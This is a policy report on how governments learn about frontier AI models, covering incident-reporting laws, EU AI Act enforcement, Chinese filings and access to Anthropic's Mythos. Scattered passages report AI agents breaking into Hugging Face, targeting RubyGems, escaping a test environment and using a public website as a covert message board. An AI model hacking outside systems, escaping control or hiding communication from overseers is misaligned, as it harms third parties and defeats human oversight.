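New York's law will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires a disclosure statement that resembles a registry entry.

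A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define "critical safety incident" identically, so a repeat of the Hugging Face hack could go unreported under all three laws for the same reasons.

### Why Washington may not hear

SB 53 allows, but does not require, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list the summaries of risk from internal use among what they may pass on, and it requires the office to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

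The internal-use summaries are the documents most likely to contain an early warning about an unreleased model, and the agencies with the expertise and authority to act on a national security threat are federal. Arnold and Llerena criticise states for keeping this information within agencies that have limited authority, and give Illinois as an example. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but California could let a few cleared federal officials read the summaries without making them public.

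Federal officials can ask the companies directly, and the companies that take part in federal testing may well tell them more than they tell California. A whistleblower can also report directly to a federal authority. But neither route gives the federal government a right to what a company has already sent to California's government.

Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own rules, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal rule need not require reports to California. If the federal government created such a rule, California could lose its reports and end up less informed than the federal government.

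### The fight over preemption

Congress could also override the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Companies would then deal with one set of rules, and reports might go to agencies better able to use them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and foreign laws are converging on a few measures for frontier developers, such as published safety frameworks, and suggests that the state laws could serve as a model for a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 is too weak for that purpose, and quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

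State officials distrust federal preemption because Congress might remove their laws and put little in their place. In December 2025 California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission could preempt state AI laws on its own authority, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Two months later Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive control, citing its past gridlock on data protection. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that he was also expanding his office's AI expertise.

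Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but they take control only in January 2027, and President Trump can still veto what they pass. The main federal proposal is a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

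SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Whether the draft would preempt its reporting duties depends on whether a court decided that they regulate model development. If they were preempted, companies could stop reporting to California without having to report to the federal government, unless the federal framework included its own reporting duties.

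## What the European Union, China and other countries compel

American companies must give the European Commission, the EU's executive, information that they do not have to give the US government. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act calls them providers, and the provider of a frontier model is almost always its developer. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

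### Two weeks to notify

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, and the Commission can amend it as technology develops, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include enough information to show that the model meets this condition, which in practice means a compute figure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can therefore act when a provider fails to notify it, as long as it learns about the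 model some other way.

The words "or of learning that it will" make the duty much more useful. If the clock started only when a run passed the threshold, a month-long run could end two weeks before the notice arrived. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, notes that companies plan training carefully and set aside the computing capacity in advance. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore expect a provider to estimate its compute, to within about 30%, before the main training run starts. This lets Brussels learn of a large run before or during training, which no American law now provides for.

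Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or said which companies have notified it. The list could be long, since Epoch AI had counted 33 models probably above the threshold by mid-2025. Some of those may be missing from it for a while, because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a list of names alone would help outsiders, who can rarely estimate the compute used to train the newest closed models.

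### What companies send to the AI Office

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

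The AI Office gets the technical documentation only when it asks for it. The documentation must cover the model's design and number of parameters, the origin of its data, and the compute, time and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, it must also describe how the company tested the model. The leading American developers have stopped publishing this information.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that fills in much of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should send three kinds of document without being asked.

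| Document | When it is due | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company adopting or updating it | How the company judges risks, which ones it accepts and who is responsible |
| Model report | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market | The model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable |
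| Serious-incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | What happened, who was harmed and what the company has done |

The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. The Commission has warned companies that have not signed the Code to expect more questions.

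A company has two days, the shortest deadline, to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes the theft of model weights. Unlike SB 53, the Code therefore covers a theft in which nobody was hurt. The reports are also fuller than California's, because a company must eventually explain the cause, any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed, and related patterns such as near misses.

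### The first four months of enforcement

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. By then, the EU had delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

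The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to fix a problem, and have a model taken off the market. Gao (2026) lists these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

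The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considered an understatement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, many of which had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none.

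A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

By October the Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. It found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials in Brussels can now legally demand information when a voluntary answer is inadequate, while officials in Washington have to ask again or look for other pressure to apply.

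In November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that the Office still had no complete count four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

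OpenAI did not formally report every incident involving its agents to the EU's AI Office. It did tell the office about the Hugging Face hack, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the formal report came after the post. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online repository of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about this. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

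OpenAI may not have broken any rule. It said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act does not make clear how bad an incident must be to count as serious, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the term narrowly. The Commission can correct such a reading, but only for incidents that someone other than the company reveals.

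The AI Office also needs staff to check what companies say. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. The staff can consult the panel of 60 scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

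In November, several research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, fine or removal for any frontier model.

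### Models the Act does not reach

The Act's duties depend on the EU market, so a company that trains a frontier model but never offers it in Europe has no obligations to the Commission for that model. The same is arguably true of a company that releases a model only to selected American organisations, at least until it plans a European release. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that European officials got to use Anthropic's strongest model only months after others did.

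The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment and attacks a real company. Lawyers quoted after the summer's incidents thought the exemption put such tests outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the same doubt.

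*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting was stronger because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI had already released. If the other, unreleased model had broken out alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. A company's most capable model is often one it has not released, so an exemption for unreleased models would often cover the models officials know least about.

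The rules have a similar gap for internal use. The Act's explanatory text treats a model as outside the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company could read that to cover a model that only writes code for its own researchers. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the notification duty can apply during training. But both are written for models that will eventually go on sale in Europe. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are not limited to such models, so the state may know more than the EU about internal use.

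### China's filings

China began collecting information about algorithms before the EU passed its AI Act. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), opened an algorithm registry in March 2022. Companies must file if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which at first mostly meant recommendation systems such as news feeds. Within ten working days of launch, they must state the service's name, its purpose and the type of algorithm, and submit a safety assessment. The CAC publishes part of each filing. Its first batch, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

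A second filing applies to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company offering such a service to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Officials treat nearly any public chatbot as meeting that condition. The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with the rules its staff used to label data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national regulator.

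A 2024 Chinese technical standard shows what officials look for. Companies had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and could refuse no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025.

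The rules call this a filing, not a licence, but companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of politically sensitive questions to companies' models, in some cases at the companies' offices. One company failed the first time without a clear explanation, and the process took months. A registry can therefore become a licensing system in practice if officials can refuse an entry and companies dare not launch without one.

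The CAC had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has kept rising. Most are ordinary commercial products, and few of the companies behind them train anything close to a frontier model. Businesses that only build on a model already on file complete a simpler local registration.

Beijing learns a lot from the filings about what a chatbot will say and rather little about how its developer trained it. The filing requirements have no compute threshold, and developers don't have to file anything when they begin a training run. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, which could reveal much more, but only for services that the rules cover.

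The Chinese government probably learns about frontier training in other ways. It controls many of the permits and subsidies for data centres, and it has told technology companies which Nvidia chips they may use and where. The officials who handle these decisions know roughly who is assembling a large cluster. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this information reaches the CAC.

China also requires some incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required it for general-purpose AI. The Chinese duty, too, mainly concerns content. A provider that finds its model producing illegal material must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities.

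### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies its safety duties to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meet other conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way of handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom officials can contact. The law does not require notice before training, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

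Britain does not require developers to tell the government that they are training a frontier model, what their tests found or that something has gone wrong, and AISI can test models only if their developers agree. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, the same month that the US government's request to American companies showed how easily AISI could lose access to their models.

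Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles on AI to come before a British bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to his office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

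There is a case for seeking a G20 agreement before passing a British law. The main frontier developers are American, and a British law would have limited force against a company that could release its models elsewhere first. But the G20 includes both China and the United States, which has resisted international regulation of AI, so an agreement may be slow and vague. Companies would also not have to disclose anything until national laws required it. Without waiting for the G20, Britain could require incident reports from companies that sell to British customers, as the EU and California have done.

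### What one government can learn from another

Some of these filings are public, so other governments can read them. They include the CAC's lists of accepted services and the companies behind them, and the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish. If the Commission publishes its list of models with systemic risk, other governments will also learn which models the Commission or the models' providers consider to be in that class.

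The confidential files are more valuable. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from the Commission how much compute an American company had used, which no federal statute entitles them to demand from the company. The AI Office might also have information about Chinese training that the CAC does not request on its forms, since a Chinese developer must also notify the office if it offers a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in Europe.

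The EU and the United States appear to have no such agreement for AI Act filings. If they did, companies might tell the Commission less, fearing that their incident reports would prompt another order like the one against Fable 5. The Commission would have to weigh the benefits of sharing the filings against the information it might no longer receive.

Other governments want a common body instead. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international organisation to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has suggested a Technology Stability Board for AI. It is doubtful that either body could see the European files, because Article 78(5) refers to sharing with regulatory authorities in other countries. An international body may not count as one, and nor may AISI, which has no regulatory powers.

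## Who can use the most capable models

American and European laws require developers to describe their frontier models, but not to list who uses them. Officials learn who has access mainly from the developer, the organisations with access, or the press. Access can also change quickly. In April 2026, about 50 organisations outside Anthropic could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June the company invited about 150 more, and no law required it to send a government their names.

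### Who keeps the records

Several groups can use a frontier model, and different organisations hold the records of what each group does.

| Who has access | What record exists | Who holds it | Does a government see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Staff accounts and activity logs | The developer | Not routinely. California receives summaries of risk from internal use, which need not name users |
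| The developer's own AI agents | Logs of the agents' actions | The developer | Not routinely, though an incident may lead officials to ask |
| Testers | Agreements and test results | The developer and the tester | CAISI and AISI know about their own tests. California makes large developers publish the extent of outside testing |
| Trusted partners | A list of organisations and logs of their use | The developer, and each partner for its own staff | The US government sometimes sees the list, by agreement |
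| Paying customers | Account, payment and usage records | The developer | Usually only if it asks about a particular customer or the developer reports abuse |
| Customers of cloud resellers | Account, payment and usage records | Mostly the cloud company | Usually only if it asks about a particular customer or the company reports abuse |
| People who download open weights | At most, a log of downloads | The site that hosts the file | No government can follow the copies |
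| People without permission | Traces in logs, if anyone finds them | The developer, or the partner or supplier they came through | Sometimes, afterwards. The EU's code covers theft of weights |

Even a developer with good records may not know who its users are. When a business buys access for its workforce, the developer may know the company's name but not which employee typed a request. The business may also build its own product on the model and serve thousands of people who never deal with the developer.

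According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), even the chosen users of Mythos Preview could reach it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services as well as through Anthropic. A government that wanted a full list of the model's users would have to ask all four companies, and then their business customers.

Nobody could compile a list of everyone who can use an open model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites Europe's experience with DeepSeek to argue that requiring a company to appoint a local representative achieves little when people can share the model's weights as files.

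### Claude Mythos in Washington

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of restricted access. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) recounts that the public first heard of the model in March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model along with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

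Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. California's SB 53 does not require a public report when a developer shares a model mainly for evaluation, so a company can lawfully keep some early use private.

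The US government learned about the model from Anthropic, which briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. It is unclear whether officials heard before the first partners did. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA could not use the model despite being briefed on it. The agency helps protect banks and power plants, and Mythos was unusually good at attacking such systems. The NSA was using the model, CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access.

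The NSA's access was odd because its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional.

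Other agencies did not know how to get the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that the agencies' technology leaders were still complaining in June about a lack of clear direction from the White House. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, two months after the announcement, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

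Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of White House limits, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The limits therefore applied inside the agency whose director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

### Who chose the users

At first Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. By the end of April the White House was opposing its plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Presumably it worried that more users would leave less capacity for the government. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing the new organisations with officials, according to Axios' *Washington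 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 2 June, the day President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The White House had opposed an expansion half that size. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision followed weeks of close work with partners, the security industry and the US government, but it is unclear whether the administration had dropped its objection.

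The export-control order came ten days later and led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone. Anthropic restored the model to selected organisations at the end of June, but needed the government's permission to do so (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Less than three months earlier, the government had only been hearing about Anthropic's choices.

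### Five months for Europe

European officials also learned about the model long before they got access to it. In April, Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the model's hacking abilities and risks, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, a Commission spokesperson argued that Anthropic had to assess risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" because it had signed the EU's code of practice. That interpretation would help the Commission learn about models the AI Act might otherwise not cover, but it gave officials no right to run them.

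On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She still described what "our analysis of the model" had found. Since her office could not use Mythos, that analysis must have relied on documents, briefings and other people's tests.

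The practical worry was that American companies would see flaws in widely used software first and leave European banks exposed. At the start of June, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU body to get access. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA still did not have the newer version, 5.1.

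OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. ENISA could use GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic was only partly responsible for the longer delay. After it offered access in June, the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. US export controls also barred foreigners from Mythos 5 for part of the summer. CEPS complained that the EU had to wait for access to a model that threatened its own infrastructure, and that Washington could block that access overnight.

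ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models. That power may have helped, though the Commission attributed ENISA's access to cooperation.

### The users nobody chose

A few people got access to Mythos Preview without any government or company choosing them. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private Discord chat group had used the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in.

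Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier's systems. It had no evidence that the access had spread further or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could presumably cut off the group's access once it found it.

The press reported the access about two weeks after it began. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, then warned other organisations about it, and its *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) cites Reuters for the incident. Cal-CSIC is part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, but Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the access to that office, because no one was reported hurt.

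The case also shows a risk of sharing a dangerous model widely. Even a developer that checks its partners carefully may know very little about their employees and suppliers.

### Choosing trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but gives no rules for choosing them. The text in the Federal Register says only that the aim is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that could benefit from covered models, but it does not say whether they can become trusted partners or how well they would have to protect a model.

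Anthropic has come closer to publishing a criterion. It chose its June partners because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few hundred places, but it would exclude almost every rural hospital. A government might reasonably want a different test, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it uses one.

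In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed that NIST publish criteria after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means that an organisation would qualify because of its work, such as running a power grid, rather than its name or connections.

The NSA's director has a say in the benchmark for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The Federation also proposes that independent research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The checks would take extra time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for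 funding.

Published criteria would reveal little to an attacker. They could require a partner to maintain critical software and pass a security audit without disclosing what Mythos can break into. A rejected applicant could also cite them in an appeal.

Without them, people have good reason to fear favouritism. A company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can fix its own software first, and may learn to build products with it sooner. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this makes taking part a competitive asset. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have given large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, and that his "openly transactional approach" invites companies to plead their case with him directly.

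No public evidence shows that a donation bought anyone a place on a partner list, but the secrecy makes the accusation hard to prove or refute. Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

Partners may have to give something other than money in return for access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that the government may ask them for sensitive information and continuing cooperation. A bank that wants early access may find it hard to refuse.

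Letting developers choose who gets access would not remove the risk of favoritism. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of Anthropic's 11 named partners, have all invested in the company. They also run or supply much of the world's computing, so Anthropic had good reason to include them, but outsiders cannot tell how much their investments influenced the choice.

Choosing partners by hand will also soon stop working. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Access at that scale requires written rules, and Anthropic is currently the one writing them.

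### Models in use before release

A developer's staff normally get a new model first, and they increasingly use it by giving tasks to agents, which may run for hours, start other agents and use the company's code and computers. An official who had only a list of authorised employees would therefore know very little about internal use. The official would also need to know what the agents can access and whether a person checks what they do.

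Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model when someone mentions it while announcing something else. In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The system used an Anthropic model that was not public.

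Readers of a story about mathematics learned that Anthropic had an unreleased model strong enough to help settle a famous problem, and that at least one other company could use it. If the proof had failed, they might not have learned either fact. Readers could not tell from the announcement how many other companies had the model or what they were doing with it. CAISI may have known more through its testing agreement, but a government without one would have had to rely on the news.

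Developers also publish some figures on internal use. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae reported that, according to an October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

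The rise from February to August is so large that it probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. The exact figure is less reliable, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models and had to decide what counts as leading a piece of research. Another developer could get a very different number with a different definition. Writing code is also a narrower job than leading research, so officials should not treat 90% and 26% as measures of the same thing.

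Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make disclosure of this kind compulsory. In October it proposed that companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes in detail a possible system that borrows from the reports public companies file with the US securities regulator.

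Each developer would report to the government in confidence every quarter, stating how much of its computing capacity went to research that AI did on its own and what share of that work a person had reviewed. If the amount of automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to say so within four business days. Estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures. Anthropic's 26% would count as an estimate, whereas an inspector could check a share of computing capacity against the company's own logs.

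The rules would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, it would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which SB 53's larger duties do not apply to. The government would publish a yearly summary, and no company could be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone.

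Congress would have to pass a law to put the proposal into effect. Companies would also argue about what counts as a "material" change, since automation can increase a little every week. The proposal still covers internal use better than a rule that applies only once a product launches. Its reports would show how much of a company's research AI was doing, but they would not identify outside companies with early access to a model, such as Physical Superintelligence.

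### Fake accounts

Once a company sells access to a model, someone can copy some of its abilities without stealing the weights, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but most leading American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

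In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee.

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests in a month, so a single account may not have looked suspicious, and Anthropic had to find patterns that linked the accounts. Anthropic holds most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily check whether it blamed the right companies.

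Governments learned about both campaigns because the companies chose to report them. The companies had commercial reasons to do so, since they were competing with the developers they accused and wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China. The accusations may still be true, but officials have reason to want to see the records themselves.

### What checking customers would add

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and a similar rule for AI companies would make this kind of fraud more expensive. Anyone can open an email account in a minute, but obtaining 24,000 convincing identities is much harder. A developer that found one fraudulent account could also look for others with the same owner or payment details.

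If better checks had shown Anthropic in June which users were foreign nationals, it might have kept Fable 5 available to many Americans. It would still have struggled with business customers, whose employees it could not identify.

Determined buyers could get around the checks by using front companies, stolen documents or resellers. A rule that covered developers but not cloud companies would leave an obvious gap. Checking customers would not have kept out the Discord group, which got in with help from someone who worked for a contractor. The checks also would not cover open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

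Checking every user's identity would also be excessive. Most people use a chatbot for homework, recipes or work emails, and many have good reasons not to hand over a passport. A collection of identity documents would also attract thieves. Anthropic's verification programme suggests a more limited approach, in which ordinary users face few checks, while people who want a model with weaker safeguards have to prove who they are and why they need it. This would not stop distillation, which requires only ordinary accounts, so developers would also need to check customers who buy access in bulk.

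### How much a government should see

Developers can verify customers without giving the records to a government. Records of conversations are often very private, since people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and political plans, and companies paste in trade secrets. If a government kept a copy, officials could search it without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, and people who feared this might stop asking about such things. A list of names alone could cause the same fear if it showed who had asked for access to a sensitive tool.

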